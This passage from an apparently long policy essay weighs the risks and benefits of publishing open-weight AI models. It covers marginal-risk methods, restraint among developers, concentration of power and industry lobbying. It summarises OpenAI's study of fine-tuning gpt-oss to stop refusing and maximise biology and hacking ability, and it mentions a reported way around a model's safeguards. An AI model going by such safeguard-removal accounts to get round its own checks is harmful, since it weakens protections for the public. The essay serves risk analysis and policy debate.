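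The effect of restraint also depends on which developer holds back. If eleven very careful developers have a 1% chance each and one careless developer has a 40% chance, the total is again 46%. It drops to 10% if the careless developer stops publishing, but hardly changes if one of the careful ones does. A promise from the company that worries most about safety may therefore reduce the risk less than the same promise from any other company.

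### What the formula leaves out

The calculation unrealistically assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. Developers read the same research and use many of the same tests. If one faulty test misled all twelve in the same way, the chance of a harmful release would be 5%, though all twelve might then publish. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone is acting for the common good. Companies also publish models to win customers and recruit engineers, so the probability of a harmful release could be higher than honest mistakes alone would suggest.

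Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They could discuss the evidence with the others. If that is impossible, each person can imagine being the most optimistic member of the group and ask whether the action would still seem worthwhile. In one version of their model, someone in a group of two should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 times the typical error. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. A developer can follow this advice without anyone's agreement, but it loses business if its competitors don't.

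*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole approach, arguing that acting without general consent usually benefits society. Bostrom and colleagues themselves describe the reverse problem, in which any member of a group can block something good, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If twelve reviewers had to approve every release, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless model, they would block 46% of harmless models. Giving everyone a veto would therefore bias decisions towards secrecy as much as the present system biases them towards publication.

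The formula also treats a release as either happening or not, but restraint often mainly delays access. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro 68 days later. For attacks on company networks, withholding GLM-5.3 would have given defenders about ten extra weeks. The delay might have been longer for writing exploits, the skill that Moonshot tried to reduce.

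Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview had a similar limit, because in the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index. But GPT-5.5 was closed too, so defenders still had time until an open-weight developer caught up, and no single closed developer could control when that happened. Defenders would have gained more time if every open-weight developer had agreed to wait three months before publishing such a model than if Z.ai alone had never published one.

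## Measuring the added risk of a release

Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and existing technology already pose. If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, a release adds less risk than the model's abilities alone would suggest. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method for assessing marginal risk that supporters of open release rely on most. Its 25 authors included academics and staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. The US Commerce Department also used the idea of marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights.

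### Six steps, with phishing as the example

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst considers one kind of misuse at a time.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Applied to phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Criminals with little skill get a model to write personal-sounding emails that trick people out of passwords or money |
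| Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open models | Phishing was common long before language models |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Spam filters, warnings in browsers and operating systems, fraud laws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Whether open models increase the harm, given all of the above | Whether emails written with an open model get past more filters or fool more people |
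| Ease of new defences | How easily society could respond | Better filters, perhaps built with the same models |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the conclusion | Whether filters will keep working, and whether writing the emails was ever the expensive part |

Suppose a gang sends 100,000 phishing emails. Filters stop 95% of them, and 1% of the people who get the other 5,000 fall for them, which makes 50 victims. If an open model makes the emails more convincing and 1.5% of recipients fall for them, the gang gets 75 victims, 25 more than it would have without the model.

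But the gang might have used a closed model instead. If the provider had banned its account after 60,000 emails, the gang would have had 65 victims, so the open model adds only 10. If an equally good open model is already available, a new one adds none. And if email companies improve their filters to stop 97% of the emails, the gang gets 45 victims even with the open model, fewer than it had at the start. These invented figures illustrate how the same model's marginal risk can be large, small or zero depending on the comparison.

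*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts this kind of calculation with real estimates for several kinds of attack, including phishing by low-skilled criminals. It estimates the harm if AI gives attackers no significant help, then the harm if they all make full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk of AI as a whole, but a developer deciding whether to publish one model needs a much narrower comparison.

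### The verdict of 2024

Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. In the phishing study, Julian Hazell used OpenAI's closed models to write personalised emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, for a fraction of a cent each. Kapoor and colleagues found that Hazell described the threat clearly but didn't examine whether such emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Hazell also didn't state the study's main assumptions, such as that cheaper writing would lead to more successful fraud.

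Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but that it couldn't establish by itself that open models had increased the risk to society. The seventh study, on sexual images of children, had measured the existing problem. It found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums studied, and it traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion.

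They also made two preliminary assessments of their own. They found that open models already posed considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people, and that defences would be difficult. They found the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no malicious users who had successfully used an open model to automate these searches, and in a small demonstration ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 found the same flaw in some code.

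The assessment of hacking was reasonable in February 2024 but is now out of date, since GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox. Kapoor and colleagues had stated its key assumption, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Stating the assumption is a strength of the method because readers can see when the conclusion needs revising. People who quote only the conclusion lose that advantage, and they often treat "nobody has shown a marginal risk" as if it meant "the marginal risk is small". In 2026, Casper and colleagues still thought it was unclear how much risk open-weight models add to that of closed ones.

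Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their method was not a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks, and it can't account for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused harmful requests. Those tests reveal little about what an attacker could do after altering the model, so OpenAI's researchers trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

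They began by rewarding the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none, which did not reduce its general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked and gave it specialist questions to practise on. It was weakest, relative to human experts, at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions and blocked websites that gave the solutions.

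The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, even when R1 could search the web. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though some differences were too small to be meaningful.

The hacking results were less worrying. The extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. On simulated networks, every model failed every time without hints. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not on a live network.

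OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach that level. The company also asked whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

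The test was far more demanding than a count of refusals, but it had several weaknesses. The researchers did not give the competing models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. On the other hand, a real attacker might have had better training data or tools. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared only test scores, although one model may be easier to run than another. That difference could matter a great deal to a small group, because gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the full version of R1 needs several.

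Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio helped with the tests, but OpenAI alone decided what the results meant. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation.

### When the baseline moves

Suppose a regulator allows each release to raise the risk by up to 10% over its level after the previous release. After *n* releases, the risk could reach 1.1^*n* times its starting level. That is about 2.1 times after eight releases and nearly 10 times after 24, even though every release passed. Testers might not notice the individual increases, since the uncertainty in some of OpenAI's gpt-oss results was several percentage points wide.

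Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo all came out between late July and early December 2026, and at that pace eight releases would take less than a year. The open-weight record on ExploitBench rose even faster than in the example, more than doubling between June and August. A developer that compared GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 would have found a smaller increase than one that compared it with GLM-5.2, which was only two months older. The scores come from different testers, and attacks don't necessarily increase in proportion to them, but the choice of baseline affects a risk estimate in the same way.

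*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open-weight release against the last as a "slippery slope." Other researchers compare it to a frog not noticing that the water is getting hotter. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without a clear jump at any one release.

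A related problem arises when companies compare themselves with less careful competitors. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (October 2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to such comparisons, some only by implication. OpenAI, for example, said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and said it would acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

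Williams and colleagues find the reasoning plausible but doubt that companies can apply it reliably, because a company often can't tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work. Two models may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. One careless company could lead several others to lower their standards at once. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where they can't imagine a regulator accepting weaker safety measures from one airline because another had killed more passengers.

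The LessWrong discussion *marginal risk is bs* gives an extreme example of the objection, in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. If one stops, the chance of at least one disaster falls only from 99.2% to 96%. Each developer's marginal risk looks smaller when the others are more reckless.

A developer that compares its model with those already available is correctly calculating the added risk of its own release. If a model with the same abilities is already public, withholding another one protects hardly anyone. But if every developer treats this result as permission to release, nobody is responsible for the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that companies might even count the models they expect from their competitors, so that each behaves recklessly because it expects the others to.

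*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a release with the best models already available and comparing it with a world that has only the technology of 2023. Developers often don't make clear which comparison they mean. The first is better for estimating what one release will change, and the second for noticing how far total risk has risen, so a developer should publish both. Comparisons with 2023 still need some interpretation after a few years, because defences such as email filters and DNA screening change too.

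European transport regulators avoid the problem by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. Because this rule allows no added risk, the allowed risk doesn't build up over repeated approvals. But a rule that strict would block almost any open-weight model that advanced the frontier, since each makes some harmful task at least slightly easier.

### Absolute thresholds

The alternative is to set a level of danger that no release may exceed, whatever else is available. OpenAI's "High" level is an example. The table compares such a threshold with a marginal standard that allows each release to add a small percentage to the existing risk.

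| Model under review | Marginal standard | Absolute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, but no better than a model already public | Publish | Withhold |
| Much better than earlier models at something that does little harm | Withhold | Publish |
| Slightly better than the last model, and just over the danger level | Publish | Withhold |

An absolute threshold works better in the last two cases. Percentage increases are misleading when the starting points differ. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* illustrates this by comparing a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% increase in deaths from sharks. If one danger kills 100,000 people a year and another kills ten, a 5% increase means 5,000 extra deaths a year from the first and one extra death every two years from the second. The paper still recommends measuring added risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks,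 but expressing the increase as an amount of harm.

In the first case, the absolute threshold may do more harm than good, because withholding the model deprives honest users of it while attackers download the public one. A developer might still have reasons to hold back, for instance if its model is easier to run or if publishing would help others build something worse. But it shouldn't claim to have prevented harm that the public model makes possible.

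Deciding where to set the threshold is also hard. Nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so developers set limits on what a model can do instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this approach with established industries, where the criteria usually rest on an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. A limit on capability can't reflect differences in defences, even though the same skill in designing viruses is more dangerous in a country whose DNA suppliers don't screen orders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check.

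In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, proposed a way to combine the two standards. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model after altering it, and setting a lower capability limit for open-weight models than for closed ones. A model goes into a green zone, where the developer may publish it; a yellow zone, which calls for staged or restricted access; or a red zone, where the developer suspends the release. The limit also depends on how well society can withstand the harm. To account for the moving baseline, developers would periodically review whether releases that were each acceptable had together created an unacceptable risk.

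This is better than either standard alone, but it leaves a lot to the developer. Tse and colleagues want a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor, and a company under commercial pressure can easily rate its own model green. They also recommend lighter evaluation for models well below the closed frontier. As the best closed models improve, a model of a given ability will fall into that category without becoming less dangerous, so the amount of testing still depends on a moving baseline.

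### Who should have to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues advise governments to consider further intervention once researchers have shown a significant marginal risk. In practice, this favours release while the evidence is missing. By contrast, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer should publish an advanced model's weights only if it has credible evidence that it can control the risks. They don't accept the lack of a catastrophe to date as evidence of safety. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly recommends that developers offer restricted access first, wait long enough for problems to appear, and publish the weights only when they are sufficiently confident.

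A lack of evidence for a danger means more if someone was likely to have found the danger had it existed. OpenAI's failure to make gpt-oss into a capable hacker is useful evidence because its researchers tried hard and had excellent tools. A developer that never tried this with its own model has learned nothing about that risk. Even careful testers miss things, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when the testers had little access or money.

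Rare harms are particularly hard to rule out. If 300 novices try to complete a dangerous task with a model's help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, 100 of every 10,000 people who tried the same task after release would succeed. No laboratory trial has come close to 300 participants with a model, and ruling out a success rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000.

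For this reason, nobody can meet a literal demand for proof of safety. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately well-funded state weapons programmes. Requiring proof of safety would in effect ban capable open-weight models, but a government that waits for proof of catastrophic danger may not get it until a catastrophe happens.

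Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions makes sense for fraud, because fraud is frequent and evidence of a mistaken release accumulates quickly. It makes less sense for catastrophic misuse, because the statistics would provide little or no warning and a developer that waits can still publish later.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model would enable an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss from publishing is 10,000 lives. Suppose also that another six months of testing would reveal the danger in four cases out of five. That would cut the chance to 0.2% and save 8,000 lives on average, so waiting is worthwhile unless six months without the weights would do more harm than that. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else will publish an equivalent model in the meantime, the saving is only about 4,000. If the tests would reveal nothing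 and nobody would use the time to improve defences, the delay would save only the people an attack would have killed during those six months.

All these numbers are invented, and this kind of calculation is easy to abuse. Anyone can attach a tiny probability of an enormous disaster to almost any technology and conclude that nobody should publish it. A developer should therefore bear the burden of proof only when its model has a measured ability that could plausibly contribute to mass harm, such as writing reliable exploits or outperforming virologists at laboratory problems. The evidence required should be obtainable. The developer should have to report the results of hostile fine-tuning, compare the model with both a current and a fixed baseline, and give access to outside testers who can publish their disagreement. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests and published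 it in August, so gathering such evidence need not delay a release for long.

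## Concentration of power and the other costs of restriction

A developer that keeps a model's weights private decides who may use the model, for what purposes and at what price. Many supporters of open release would object to this power even if criminals could never misuse closed models, because they think the owners of the strongest AI could come to dominate everyone who has to ask them for access.

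### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) gives one of the fullest early versions of this argument. Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, possibly enforced through licences. Many of its authors had links to OpenAI or Google.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee will allow the public only a restricted service, such as a chat window, while the company's staff keep the full model. The full model is far more powerful because its owners can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build its successor. Their lead therefore grows with each generation. Outsiders who want that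 power will steal the weights, spend the roughly $100 million it then cost to train a leading model, or get themselves appointed to run the companies and agencies in charge. Howard expects this to divide society into "haves" and "have-nots", a division that may end in violence and would be very hard to undo.

Howard accepts that some people would misuse open models, but thinks most would use them to create and protect. That reply works better for software flaws than for contagious diseases. He also concedes that if AI's abilities level off, licensing would be little worse than a nuisance. His fears apply only if AI becomes enormously powerful, which is also when misuse of public weights would be most dangerous. He thought there was time to wait and learn, and cited an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. The models of 2026 make that estimate a poor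 reason for waiting.

More recent writers worry less about violence and more about accountability. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system." Chatham House calls concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI and complains that policy debates often ignore it. Writing in Fortune (2026), the investor David Siegel concedes that publishing a model differs from publishing a research paper, since the model has the ability that the paper only describes. He still favours openness and points out that society doesn't respond to the dangers of science by classifying physics. But the United States has kept the design of nuclear weapons secret since the 1940s while leaving most of physics public. That precedent supports restricting a few dangerous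 abilities and publishing the rest.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 mainly to vetted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everybody to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

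The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

The government lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

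Politicians abroad treated the order as proof that the United States had a "kill switch". In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) groups the order with similar events. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.2 at the time of the order and advertised it as an alternative to models that can suddenly disappear. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in a day.

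IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks the order was meant to deal with a safety problem, not to target Europe, and that officials used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. The models were equally unavailable in the United States and France. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. A Harvard Law Review essay doubts that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as "releasing" technology under the export rules.

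IAPP's account of the motive is convincing, but a hospital that depends on the model loses the same service whether officials meant to harm it or merely chose a clumsy legal tool. A hospital running downloaded weights would have kept the service. But the government could act within hours only because Anthropic controlled all access to the models. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, that control would have been extremely valuable, and publishing the weights would have destroyed it.

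### Price, privacy and research

Open-weight models are usually much cheaper to use than the best closed ones. Gordon gives the price of a million tokens of output as $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5. A company that generates 10 billion tokens a year would pay about $35,000 for V4 Pro and $500,000 for Fable 5. V4 Pro is the weaker model, and performed roughly as well as closed models from February and March. But a company that sorts invoices or drafts routine letters may not need a stronger one.

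Many customers seem to have made this choice. In one week of June, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many competing models, all came from Chinese companies. OpenRouter's customers can switch easily and probably care more about price than most. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reports a broader figure from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said in January that open models produced one in every four tokens. Nvidia benefits if people believe this, but it is also well placed to estimate the share because it sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry.

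Privacy is another reason to download a model. Anthropic requires customers of Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists analyzing sensitive data and regulated professional work among the legitimate uses of open models. Fortune (2026) points out that a company can run a Chinese model on its own cloud machines without sending anything to China, though it may still worry about its reputation or a future American ban.

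Scientists depend on open weights too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". He values open-weight models because researchers can study and modify them more freely than closed ones.

How much researchers need the weights depends on the project. A discussion on the podcast AXRP (2023) covers KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go. Researchers found strange but otherwise weak strategies that reliably beat it, then worked with KataGo's developers to check whether each fix held. They only needed to play against the program, so a hosted version would have been enough in principle. But they had to play an enormous number of games, which was far more practical on their own computers than over the internet.

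Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights. Elizabeth Seger, who led a 2023 report on open release at the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out on the podcast that researchers still struggled to understand small models, so a lack of access to the largest ones was not holding them back. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that some important questions are about how large models differ from small ones. Together, these points suggest that publishing older or smaller models serves much of this research but not all of it.

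Seger would instead give approved researchers what they need without publishing the weights. In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, she describes letting only people the developer has vetted download the model, perhaps with a slight change to each copy so that investigators can trace a leak. Developers could also offer better programming interfaces that let researchers examine or adjust a model remotely. She thinks these arrangements would be less secure than full secrecy but more secure than publication.

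Giving vetted researchers access to a model could work well for an established laboratory. It would do less for a student, or for a scientist in a country the developer distrusts, who might not qualify. A company that chooses which researchers may examine its model can also exclude its harshest critics. An independent body could do the vetting instead, but somebody would have to fund it and give it the authority to overrule the company.

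### The July letter

The general argument for openness became an industry campaign in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. A few days later, reports emerged that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones, and threatened sanctions. On 24 July, Huang shared the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in his first post on X.

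The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. Its signatories compare AI with open-source software and claim that openness improves security. They also argue on economic grounds that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and can save the expensive models for the hardest problems. They expect competition among chip makers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among the companies that train models. They think customers should be able to keep their own data and switch suppliers without losing what they have built.

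The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and altered copies are hard to trace. They reply that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They ask the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation and want narrow laws against its unlawful forms.

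Microsoft and 24 other organisations signed at first. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

| What the signatories sell | Examples | How open weights could help them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell; later AMD and Intel | Everyone who runs a model needs hardware |
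| Cloud computing | Microsoft; later Amazon | Customers rent machines to run downloaded models |
| Software that uses AI | Replit, Box, ServiceNow | Models cost less, and no single supplier can dictate terms |
| Models with public weights | Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection | Restrictions would directly affect their products |
| Access to closed models | OpenAI and Google, both later | A ban would set a precedent for government control of their own releases |

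### Commercial motives

In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) doubts that principle explains much of this support. She points out that OpenAI and Anthropic want to rely less on Nvidia's chips, so companies running open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit, which sells programming tools but doesn't currently make its own models, told her that Chinese competition would put welcome pressure on prices. She suspects OpenAI worried mainly that officials would decide which models a company may offer, because it had just had to work closely with them before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

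Meta's position has changed with its circumstances. In a July 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open release would prevent a small number of companies from concentrating power. He also acknowledged that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not rely on selling access to models for income, so giving them away cost it little. A year later, when Meta was spending heavily on trying to build superintelligence, he wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Meta still signed the 2026 letter, but supporting other companies' freedom to publish doesn't commit it to publishing its own best model.

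Anthropic's motives deserve the same suspicion. It makes its money by selling access to models that nobody else can offer. In May investors valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to go public. If free models become good enough for most customers, AI will become more like a commodity, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that this could reduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's profit margins. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that closer scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules favor the largest companies by making it harder for others to compete.

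Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his own from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted stricter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

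Opposing the ban went against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, but the first two measures would slow down the Chinese companies that undercut its prices. Compulsory tests would apply to Anthropic too, although a company of its size can afford them more easily than a small competitor. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which would reduce but not remove this advantage.

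These interests are a good reason to check each side's factual claims, and neither side offered much evidence in July. The signatories based their claim about security largely on the history of open-source software. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where he expected an attack to take far less time to prepare than a defence. He acknowledged that only testing could settle such questions.

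### Whether public weights spread power

Publishing a model gives everyone the same file, but running it requires computing power, most of which belongs to a few companies and countries. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that even the most open AI depends on chips, data and software tools that large technology companies control, so openness alone does not make the industry more democratic.

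Suppose each running copy of Kimi K3 needs 20 advanced chips. A company with a million chips could run 50,000 copies at once, and a university with 200 could run ten. With the same model, the company could test thousands of times as many drug designs or write thousands of times as much propaganda. Zuckerberg relied on this inequality in his 2024 essay to answer the concern about malicious use. He expected governments and large institutions to use their greater computing power to keep smaller attackers in check. If safety depends on the largest institutions staying ahead, public weights can hardly make everyone equally powerful.

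A lack of computing power also limits national independence in AI. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen quoted by The Decoder, thinks Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity to support new developers. The French AI and Digital Council, which defends open models, concludes that Europe must have enough computing power to develop its own models.

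Countries that download their models also depend on whoever publishes the next one. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one. A European ministry that builds its services on Chinese weights can keep the current version indefinitely, but it has no right to a successor. If the Chinese government stopped further releases, the ministry's model would gradually become obsolete, though this would be much less disruptive than suddenly losing a service.

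Open weights also limit what a closed provider can demand. If customers can switch to a free model about six months behind the frontier, the provider can't raise prices or impose unpleasant conditions indefinitely. Seger thinks the size of this effect depends on which models will produce most of the economic value. If smaller models are good enough for most work, open weights will make a large difference to competition. If nearly all the value comes from models that cost billions to train, publishing one would barely threaten the leading company, because few others could afford to develop it further.

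Open weights therefore do least to reduce the power that Howard fears most. A company or government with a large lead would probably keep its best model to itself, and giving everyone else access to weaker models would not remove that lead. Amodei's main worry is a case like this, in which an authoritarian state trains a model in secret and uses it for military superiority or repression. Open weights may also help such a state directly. The surveillance tool that OpenAI discovered in 2025 appeared to run on Meta's Llama, and its users did not need the world's strongest model.

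### Tyranny and mass attack

However bad concentrated power would be, it is a decisive reason against a restriction only if the restriction makes it noticeably more likely. Supporters of openness sometimes reject restrictions simply because they consider concentrated power the greater danger.

Let *a* be the amount by which a restriction reduces the probability of a mass attack, and *t* the amount by which it increases the probability of lasting tyranny. Let *A* and *T* be the harm each would do, and *C* the ordinary costs, such as higher prices and lost research. The restriction is worthwhile if *aA* is greater than *tT* + *C*. Suppose tyranny would be ten times as bad as the attack, and ignore the ordinary costs. A restriction that made an attack one percentage point less likely would be justified if it made tyranny 0.05 percentage points more likely, but not if it made tyranny 0.2 points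 more likely.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and people disagree about how to compare a massacre with decades of oppression. The formula is still useful because people have to apply the same reasoning to both sides when they use it. If others will soon publish an equivalent model, one developer's restraint does little to prevent an attack and little to concentrate power. A law that binds every developer could have a large effect on both dangers.

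How much a restriction concentrates power depends on how broad it is. Delaying one model by three months, or leaving advanced virology out of its public version, would barely change who holds power. A permanent ban on publishing any model near the frontier would leave a small number of companies, and the governments that can give them orders, in control of the most useful technology of the period. Howard points out that fully enforcing such a ban would require governments to watch what people do on their own computers.

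The two dangers can also reinforce each other. After an attack that killed many thousands of people, frightened voters might accept far more surveillance and central control than anyone proposes now, so preventing the attack would also protect their freedom. But restrictions also give officials a tool they can misuse. Anthropic, Amodei's company, supports giving government the power to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The June order gave the company no detailed reasons and took effect before any independent body had examined the evidence.

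## Which restrictions have been tried or proposed, and whether they could work

No major government bans developers from publishing the weights of their own models. Existing laws mostly require developers to test models and report the results, and stricter proposals have either failed or remained drafts. Governments can require tests or licences before a release and apply export controls at release. Afterwards, they can still act through the websites that host the files, the companies that rent out computers, and the courts, and they can improve defences against attack.

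### American policy since 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the results in July 2024 and advised the government not to restrict such models yet. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended a standing programme in which officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one, if necessary by limiting access to the weights.

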